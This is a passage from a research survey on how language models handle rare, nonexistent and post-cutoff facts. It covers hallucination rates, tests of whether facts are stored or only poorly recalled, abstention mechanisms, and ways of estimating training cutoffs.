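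Niimi's study covers one model and 100 references. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 9,108 papers from eight fields. The researchers gave each model a paper's title and year and asked it to name the paper's authors. They then calculated the share of names in the combined real and generated lists that were wrong or missing. If a paper has three authors and the model names one of them plus someone else, three of the four names are wrong or missing, an error rate of 75%.

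All three models had error rates above 98% for papers with at most two citations. For the most-cited papers, the error rate was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Papers with at most two citations made up 37% of the 1.92 million from which the researchers drew their sample.

The prompt did not let the models decline to answer, so an assistant that can say "I don't know" may invent fewer names. GPT-4o could often pick the right author list from four options, so a model that writes a wrong list may still have learned something about who the authors are.

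Zhong and colleagues also checked whether a paper's citation count is a reasonable stand-in for how often it appears in training data. In two public collections, they counted the documents containing each paper's title and its first author's name. The average was close to zero for papers with up to four citations and generally rose as citations increased.

### Names that appear nowhere

Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no matching documents, because a count of zero probably meant that the entity linker had made a mistake. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) deliberately study names with a count of zero. They recombined parts of real concepts to create 62,411 nonexistent ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", from "nuclear chemistry", and an event called "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no exact match in Dolma, a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens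 that the Allen Institute used to train an earlier OLMo model. A web search flagged 4.6% of the names checked as possibly real, but removing these did not change the findings.

Any reply that does not abstain counts as a hallucination. The six models that took the full test failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether a concept exists and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means, perhaps because the second question assumes that the concept exists. Overall hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

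Newer and larger models had the same weakness. On a subset of technical terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 6% of the time when asked whether a term existed and 42% of the time when asked what it meant. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights explained 51% of the nonexistent terms, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion explained 26%.

Jung and Gonen propose using nonexistent concepts as a stand-in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates for nonexistent concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare concepts (at most 15 matches in Dolma), but only 0.306 with those for common concepts (at least 500 matches). The models also declined in similar ways for rare and nonexistent concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a similar name.

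Nonexistent names are therefore useful for predicting whether a model will attempt an answer about something rare, and nobody has to compile correct answers for them. But they can't be used to measure accuracy on rare subjects, because any explanation of "entermolecule chemistry" is wrong, while a model may explain a rare disease correctly or abstain when it could have done so.

### Law, medicine and less-resourced languages

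In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues tested models on questions about US federal court cases. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), hallucination rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that models often hallucinate about the procedural rules of lower courts, local statutes and rarely cited cases, even when they do well on bar exam questions.

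Newer models invent fewer cases, although progress has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight successive ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name belonged to a different case. The rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

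The fame of the cited cases doesn't explain these differences. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations. GPT-4o hallucinated far less often, even though it cited less famous cases, with a median as low as 105. To measure the effect of fame, researchers would have to compare famous and obscure cases within the same model.

The evidence on rare diseases is more limited. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even though the prompt described the relevant signs. They give no comparable figure for common diseases, and diagnosis requires more than recalling facts.

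Specialist training does not reliably make a model more cautious about unfamiliar terms. In Jung and Gonen's tests, MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, failed to abstain on 47% of questions about nonexistent medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But BioMistral failed more often than the general Mistral model it was based on (76% against 67%), and SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral, also failed more often than the general model on legal terms (90% against 64%).

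The largest test for less-resourced languages uses Arabic. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) collected 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five open models about each in both Arabic and English. They asked every question eight times and called a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter of the valid answers were right. By this measure, 67–93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language.

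The language of the question mattered less than the subject. For gpt-oss-120B, the largest model, 75.2% of the facts counted as unknown when the questions were in Arabic and 67.2% when they were in English. For a Gemma model with 31 billion weights, the figures were 83.1% and 80.0%. Some of these answers may have been right, because most of the automatic grader's mistakes were correct answers marked wrong.

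Popularity helped surprisingly little. Even among the 10% of facts with the most page views, every model failed to learn more than half. Page views may be a poor measure of how often a subject appears in the training data, since readers of Arabic Wikipedia may often look up subjects that the data rarely covers. The models also tended to miss the same facts. For pairs of models from different families, 75–91% of the facts unknown to either model were unknown to both, as one would expect if their training data had similar gaps.

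Language had a much larger effect on abstention. Llama 3.1 8B expressed doubt about 51.5% of its unknown facts in Arabic but only 5.0% in English. A question about Arab culture may therefore get a confident false answer in English but an expression of doubt in Arabic.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often facts occur in OLMo's training data and found that, in several languages, the model was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly. This pattern appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger.

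### Other differences between rare and common facts

Rare facts are often recent. A paper published shortly before a model's training cutoff has had little time to collect citations or appear in the training data. Niimi asked for recent papers and did not separate the effect of age from that of citations. Zhong and colleagues used papers published by 2019 and adjusted for year, field, number of authors and title length. Each doubling of citations still lowered the odds of an error by 34–36%. One doubling would lower a 50% chance of an error to about 40%.

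Kandpal and colleagues found that questions about rare facts were not harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions with few matching documents, while models answering without the text showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers gave models the right paragraph, the models also did better on rare questions than on common ones.

Similar names are a more serious problem. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that 59 of its 1,400 questions named a researcher who shared an exact name with another established researcher. Another 29 had an ambiguous place, institution or other subject. Most of these were in the more obscure tiers. Removing them hardly changed the results, but in a less careful test, ambiguous questions could easily look like gaps in a model's knowledge. Answer keys are also less reliable for obscure subjects. When the study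 checked one group of candidate questions against the web, about 33–46% of the obscure ones failed the check.

Shared names and phrases can also inflate the counts. Zhong and colleagues searched Google for the title "Is this tragic or comic" with the author "H. White". The paper has no citations, but the search returned 49.3 million results.

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) avoided many of these problems by asking about the same fact in two directions. The researchers counted names in Dolma and found that about two-thirds of the people, places and other subjects they checked had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and only 5% had more than 100,000. They then paired common names with rare ones. One OLMo model agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. In general, the larger OLMo model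 recognised more facts when the common name came first.

Both questions about the Maradonas concern the same fact, so the difference can't be explained by the fact's age or by the number of documents that mention both brothers. The reversal curse may contribute if most texts name Diego first. The model may also be more likely to answer yes when a question opens with a famous name, whether or not it has learned anything about the brother.

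## Tests of whether a fact is missing or stored but not recalled

A count of documents can predict that a model will get a question wrong, but it can't explain the error. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. Both happened in the experiments with invented people, where some networks learned almost nothing about rarely mentioned people and another memorised biographies but could not answer questions about them. A missing fact calls for more data or a larger model, while a stored fact calls for training or prompting that helps the model recall it.

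### The WikiProfile test

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test of whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but fails to recall it. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data. The paper's example is a question asking which band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. A model that fails to name Oasis may still complete the Wikipedia sentence about the band's first gig, and may even answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played. In that case the fact is in the weights, but the model failed to recall the band when given the club.

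WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten tasks for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Two tasks test encoding. The model receives the article text that precedes Paterson's name, then either continues the text or answers a question about the bassist. Four tasks test recall without the article. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday wording, and two ask for the band. The questions about the band are reverse questions, because the article names the band before the bassist. The other four tasks are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

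Each model answered every question eight times. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = c/(c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct and ungradable answers don't count, so three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four ungradable ones give a grade of 0.75. A model *encodes* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, without thinking. It *knows* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues measured knowledge with and without thinking and sorted the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models.

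| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
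| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98.1% of the facts, GPT-5 encoded 95.3%, and GPT-5.2 encoded 92.1%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25.8% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7%. Even with thinking, recall failures outnumbered encoding failures in both models.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size improves encoding more than recall. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85.2% to 23.1%, while the share encoded but not recalled without thinking rose from 13.5% to 40.2%. The second share rose partly because the largest model had encoded more facts that it could then fail to recall. Among encoded facts, the share recalled without thinking rose from about 6% to 47%, so both encoding and recall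 improved with size.

A subject's popularity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages. Some of the errors that have been linked to how few documents mention a subject may therefore be failures of recall.

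Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder for any model and were easier for nine of the 13. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the association between the two names but have trouble producing the earlier one. However, recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and the wording of a question can help rule out some options. When the question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, one of the four options is Friends Again, which can be ruled out without knowing the fact.

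Rewording made no detectable difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons, unlike in the network trained on fixed biographies. This is probably because facts in Wikipedia also appear elsewhere on the web in different words.

### What the test can establish

The definition of knowledge is stricter than the definition of encoding. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but as known only after four out of four, in both directions. GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of the facts it had encoded when all four questions count, and about 17% on direct questions alone. The recall gap therefore appears under either measure, but its size depends partly on the stricter definition. The choice of 0.5 as the threshold matters less, because encoding in the strongest models stayed close to saturation even at 0.99.

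A larger limitation is the choice of facts. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that the test would also work on small models. They used Wikipedia articles whose opening text had at least 50 words, and discarded any fact with a question that was ambiguous or had several possible answers. Even the least-viewed fifth of these pages covers subjects that someone thought worth an encyclopedia article. The 95–98% result therefore doesn't measure how much models have stored about a local official, a minor academic paper or a student contest that Wikipedia barely mentions. Even the leading models missed most questions on the rarest tier of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, but that study didn't test encoding. Those facts may be missing, stored but not recalled, or a mixture of the two.

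The passage used as a cue, usually about 100 words long, may also help a model guess by narrowing the possibilities, even though it never contains the answer and the researchers tried to exclude answers that were easy to predict from it. One way to measure this effect would be to give models similar passages about events after their training cutoff, which they could complete only by inference or luck.

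Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, address the same difficulty with a much smaller cue. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy. The gain depended on how much the correct token revealed, so it was small in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

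If a model corrects its error when given the first token of the right answer, that doesn't prove it had stored the fact, because the token gives information about the answer. So Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that began the same type of answer and to which the model had given equal probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. They could also solve most of the errors that the cue corrected through sampled reasoning, without the cue. This is better evidence of stored knowledge than the corrections alone. But when the researchers searched over possible first characters without using the right answer, accuracy hardly improved, because the models still ranked their own wrong beginnings higher.

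### How thinking recovers facts

Models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the WikiProfile facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points on the least-viewed pages and 11.3 on the most-viewed. For GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

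These questions need no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Thinking could make answers more varied, so that a model asked eight times where Oasis first played would say the Boardwalk once or twice by chance.
- It could let the model infer the answer, for example from the facts that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for new bands.
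- It could help the model reach a fact it has already stored, perhaps by first producing other details about the band's early years.

Models trained to think became right more consistently, which greater variety would not explain. The Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, mostly became less consistent, so training may matter.

It is harder to rule out that thinking helps models infer facts rather than recall them. Thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that models had not encoded, which suggests that it mainly works on stored facts. The strongest models provide very few cases for this comparison. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts and recovered about six. GPT-5-mini provides more cases, and it recovered about 52% of the encoded facts it had not recalled directly, compared with 19% of about 360 unencoded facts. But a model that has not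 encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what the intermediate text contributes by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simple questions based on Wikidata. A single "Let me think." helped less. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation, which the model can apparently use even when the added text has no useful content. On SimpleQA, the benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

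The content of the thinking also helped. Without thinking, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from this text, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking turned off. It again answered Birendra, but when given meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, lists of related facts worked better than meaningless text. The model seems to use each fact it recalls as a cue for the next, much as a passage serves as a cue in WikiProfile.

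Unlike a Wikipedia passage, the intermediate facts that serve as cues here may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked each one by asking the same model about it separately, with web search. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were right and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the Wikidata questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when they compared different attempts at the same question.

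### Training that improves or damages recall

If a model has stored many facts that it can't recall, training it on other facts might make the stored ones easier to recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* by rewarding models for correct short answers given without thinking. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% relative to the starting level. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a general question set, and from 23.5% to 31.4% on PopQA. The gains carried over between most question sets, so the models had not just learned the answer style of one set.

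Before this training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. Among questions the model first got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those where the right answer had appeared in at least 65 of the 128 samples, about half of those where it had appeared in 9–16, and only 6–13% of those where it had never appeared. Given 256 attempts, the original model could usually produce the answers that training had made reliable. The training therefore seems to have moved probability towards answers the model could already produce.

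SimpleQA was the exception. Llama's accuracy there was 5.4% before training and 4.7% afterwards, and the other two main models hardly changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method works poorly when a model almost never produces a correct answer that can be rewarded. The most obscure facts may be missing altogether or stored too weakly for this training to reach. The result doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities, but it shows that improving recall has limits for a small model.

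Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on a specialist subject lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed stable or rose slightly. Some of the facts lost in the earlier fine-tuning experiments may likewise have become harder to recall without being erased. But the multiple-choice tests covered different facts, so these scores alone can't show that the model still recognised the trivia answers it no longer gave.

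### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Researchers can look for stored facts in the internal state of an open model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if it was missing, and paired every right answer with every wrong one. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher.

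One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Each of the two right answers was paired with each of the four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, and asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five. A probe, a simple classifier trained to judge answers from the model's internal state, ranked the right answer higher in all eight.

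The probe's score was on average 40% higher than that of the best method based on the model's outputs, with differences ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Ordinary resampling is unlikely to recover such an answer. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to the candidates.

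The probe learned from labelled answers to other questions of the same four kinds, so some of its success may come from recognising general signs that an answer is plausible. It will also sometimes rank the right answer first by luck when there are few wrong candidates. The results come from small models and a single wording of each question. They support the idea that a model can store more facts than it outputs, but the 40% is a difference in ranking scores, not the share of the model's errors that concern facts it has stored.

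### Familiar names and failed abstention

A model that can't recall a fact can still decline to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals inside two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B that help determine whether the model declines. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost exclusively on names the model could answer questions about, such as LeBron James or the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Others were active on unfamiliar names, such as "Turquoise Submarine" or the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same features separated known from unknown names across players, films, cities and songs.

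Amplifying the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar names and decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer about. Overall, however, amplifying the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

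The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, which rely on that attention to retrieve facts about the name. Dang and colleagues saw a similar loss of attention to names after fine-tuning on new facts.

These features can't show whether a fact is missing. Ferrando and colleagues labelled a name "unknown" if the model got every tested detail about it wrong, and they acknowledge that the model may have stored some of those details without recalling them. The features therefore track what the model can readily recall, which is useful for deciding when it should decline to answer.

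Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and introduced the research in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model declines to answer by default, and that features for known names, such as Michael Jordan, switch that response off. A familiar name, such as that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, can suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the particular fact requested. A person can be famous while most facts about them are rare, so recognising the name is a poor guide to whether the model can answer.

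A famous name can displace an obscure one. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), the prompt describes Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist, but the model gives a much higher probability to Elon Musk. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models decline to describe little-known people, while others always write a confident biography.

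Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined when ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights settle on answering or abstaining. Parts of the network that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers. Parts that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. On average, the models favoured answering 27% of unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). Amplifying the parts that favour answering tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals, but amplifying those that favour abstaining even a thousandfold barely reduced unsupported answers. The 27% isn't an error rate for rare facts, because the questions had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage. The results do show that a model can contain a usable signal that it should abstain and still answer.

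## Questions dated before and after the training cutoff

Facts about events after the training cutoff can't be in a model's weights, so a wrong answer about them can't be a failure of recall. Questions about these events should therefore show what a model does when it certainly lacks a fact. But the cutoff is hard to locate in practice, because accuracy often falls well before the official date and models also give outdated answers even when their training data included the newer ones.

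### Why the cutoff is not a clean line

Training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly because people are still writing about them when the data is collected. A tax rule that changed in the final month may appear in a few news reports, but the textbooks, court rulings and passing mentions come later. A fact that eventually becomes common can therefore be a long-tail fact in the training data.

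Old text also reappears in newer training data. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, which repeatedly crawls the web. In the 2024 and 2025 crawls that Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) used for *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, only about 30–40% of the web addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how far back this moves a model's effective cutoff. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and calculated several models' perplexity on the opening of each version. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so an average loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. The researchers took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for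 Wikipedia.

Three models trained on a collection called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the month the Pile's copy of Wikipedia was made. RedPajama's effective cutoff was mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that training data were versions from before 2023.

They identified two causes: newer crawls contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences, such as extra spaces or different citation numbers. The developers of one dataset excluded everything from wikipedia.org, but Wikipedia text still got in from other websites. The Pile's developers had less trouble because they used relatively little web text and included their Wikipedia copy three times. Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile without those repeats had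 an earlier effective cutoff. Removing duplicates can therefore make a model's knowledge older if it removes extra copies of the newest version.

The method gave a different result for *New York Times* articles, which each report one day's news instead of replacing an earlier version. Perplexity on these rose in early 2020, when the crawls in the models' training data ended. Old copies are therefore mainly a problem for facts that change. Perplexity shows only which version's wording a model predicts best, not which facts it can state. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) directly tested small OLMo 2 models' answers about 18 recurring facts and found that the answers did not clearly match a single year.

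### Locating the cutoff from a model's answers

Calculating perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used only models' answers in *LLMLagBench*. They started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, and selected 1,713 by hand, or about seven for each week. They kept questions whose answers nobody could have known in advance, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare). They instructed models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate.

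Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers then put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find sudden changes in the average. PELT divides the series into segments so as to minimize the variation in scores within segments plus a penalty for each division.

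Suppose the scores are 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the squared error of a segment is the sum of squared distances from its average. As one segment, the series has an average of 1 and a squared error of 8. Splitting it in the middle reduces the squared error to zero but adds the penalty, so the algorithm makes the split if the penalty is below 8. The algorithm can find several changepoints, which is useful if a model's knowledge declines in stages.

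The table gives results for seven of the models. The last column covers questions dated after the final changepoint.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gives | Changepoints | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46.1% |
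| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |

Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI states. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, so the model may have picked up the date from text about older systems.

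Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may correspond to different stages of training. But in their results, at least 11 models from nine companies, including Meta, Mistral, Amazon and Moonshot, have a first changepoint between 19 and 26 February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the models may share a gap in their web data. The later changepoints are better evidence of a cutoff, since they differ between models and often fall near the cutoff date the developer gives.

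A model's score can also drop because it declines to answer more questions. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of questions even in its best period and 46.8% in the middle one. Post-training may teach a model to decline questions about recent months that its pretraining data covered, in which case the method would place the cutoff too early.

On questions dated after the cutoff, the models that rarely abstain are mostly wrong. Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.14 points per question, so at most about 14% of its replies earned any points. It abstained on only 12.6%, so it answered more than 70% of the questions incorrectly. By the same calculation, GPT-OSS-120B answered almost half incorrectly. These models were explicitly allowed to say "I don't know", and users seldom give that permission.

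*HindsightBench* (2026) estimates that the training cutoff is June 2025 for GPT-5.5, February 2025 for Kimi K2.6 and July 2025 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek's own summary for V4 Flash mentions data collected up to about May 2025, so an estimate can be later than the developer's date as well as earlier. *FinCutBench* (2026) measures financial knowledge month by month in models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 5.5. It also compares models on the same questions to check how much question difficulty affects the results. This check could help explain the February 2023 changepoints.

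### Invented, outdated and denied events

A model that lacks a recent fact can invent an answer, give an old answer as if it were current, or deny that anything has happened. A single accuracy score combines all three errors.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, separated invented answers from outdated ones by comparing them with a list of people who had held the post. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, gave Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf held the office at the model's cutoff, but Josh Shapiro had since replaced him. For the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model gave Thomas Tuchel, who had left before its cutoff, so a later cutoff alone might not have prevented the error. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it gave a name that was not on the list of coaches. The researchers class this as an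 invention, though they note that the list may be incomplete.

Pęzik and colleagues describe how a model might deny an event. George Foreman died on 21 March 2025, but a model asked for the date might reply that he is still alive. This reply contradicts the question, so the user at least has a reason to check. The researchers did not count denials separately and warn that their automatic grader could mark such a reply as correct.

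Outdated answers are hard to catch by measuring a model's confidence, because the model may have learned the old fact very well. Elbadry and colleagues tested methods for detecting them on 3,511 questions about officials, coaches, chairpersons and owners. They measured how often each method gave a higher score to a fact that had changed since the cutoff than to one that had not. Guessing would succeed half the time. Methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of correctness succeeded 49–56% of the time, while a probe trained on the internal states of six models succeeded 80–93% of the time.

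A model can't have learned about a change that happened after its training, so the probe presumably detects signs that a fact was likely to change, such as an official nearing the end of a term. This would still help in deciding which answers to look up. In a simulation where only 20% of answers could be checked, the probe found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a simpler method based on how often such facts change.

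### How old answers outlast new ones

A model trained on text from after January 2023 may still answer "Wolf" when asked who is governor of Pennsylvania, even if some of that text names Shapiro. Suppose its training data contains 900 sentences naming Wolf as governor and 100 naming Shapiro, with no dates in the surrounding text. The average loss on these sentences is lowest when the model assigns Wolf a probability of 0.9 and Shapiro 0.1. The loss gives no extra weight to the newer name, so the model tends to produce the answer that was true for longer.

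Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, showed this competition with 20,148 questions based on Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The researchers compared a model's answers with the correct ones for each year, scoring the overlap in words from 0 to 100. The largest Llama 2 model, with a cutoff of September 2022, matched the 2019 answers best. It scored 17.2 against the 2022 answers, but 55.9 when each question was scored against the year that fitted best. Some of those matches will be accidental, because the test questions had about 17 different answers on average.

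Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, choosing questions it already had some chance of answering correctly. On questions from other Wikipedia pages, its score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9. Adding the year and five examples to the prompt instead raised the score to 27.4. Neither method supplied the answers to the test questions, so the model must already have stored many of the newer answers. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not shift the model towards recent answers, so practice with the question format cannot explain the shift.

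More recent models show the same tendency. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on a reform of 1 July 2025 that reduced Vietnam's 63 provinces to 34. At least 20 of the models had information about the reform. When asked about old addresses in questions that gave no date, 14 of those 20 named only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

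The position of the date also mattered. Some chat products put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user doesn't see. In a smaller test of 12 models with thinking turned off, ten still gave only the old province for 68–100% of addresses when the date was in the system prompt. Most models did better with the same date in the question. The test used only 80 addresses, each run once, but it suggests that telling a model the date is not enough to make it use its newest knowledge.

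Hossain and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Phan and Nguyen, found a much smaller bias toward older answers in four open base models. They looked at changes of office-holder where the newer name was still recoverable from the model. The older name had the higher probability in 4.1–10.3% of cases, and adding a one-line date restored the newer name in 61–81% of these. The size of the bias therefore varies greatly with the subject and the test. Vietnam's old provinces had appeared in decades of text, while many models' training data covered the new ones for a few months at most.

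Models also have trouble ignoring later knowledge. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, selected 900 events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They told it to act as if its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model correctly answered "no" only 72% of the time on average. Having it first restate the restriction and recall relevant facts with their dates raised this to 89.5%. A model can therefore know when an event happened without reliably using the date to answer.

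### Medical guidelines and statutes

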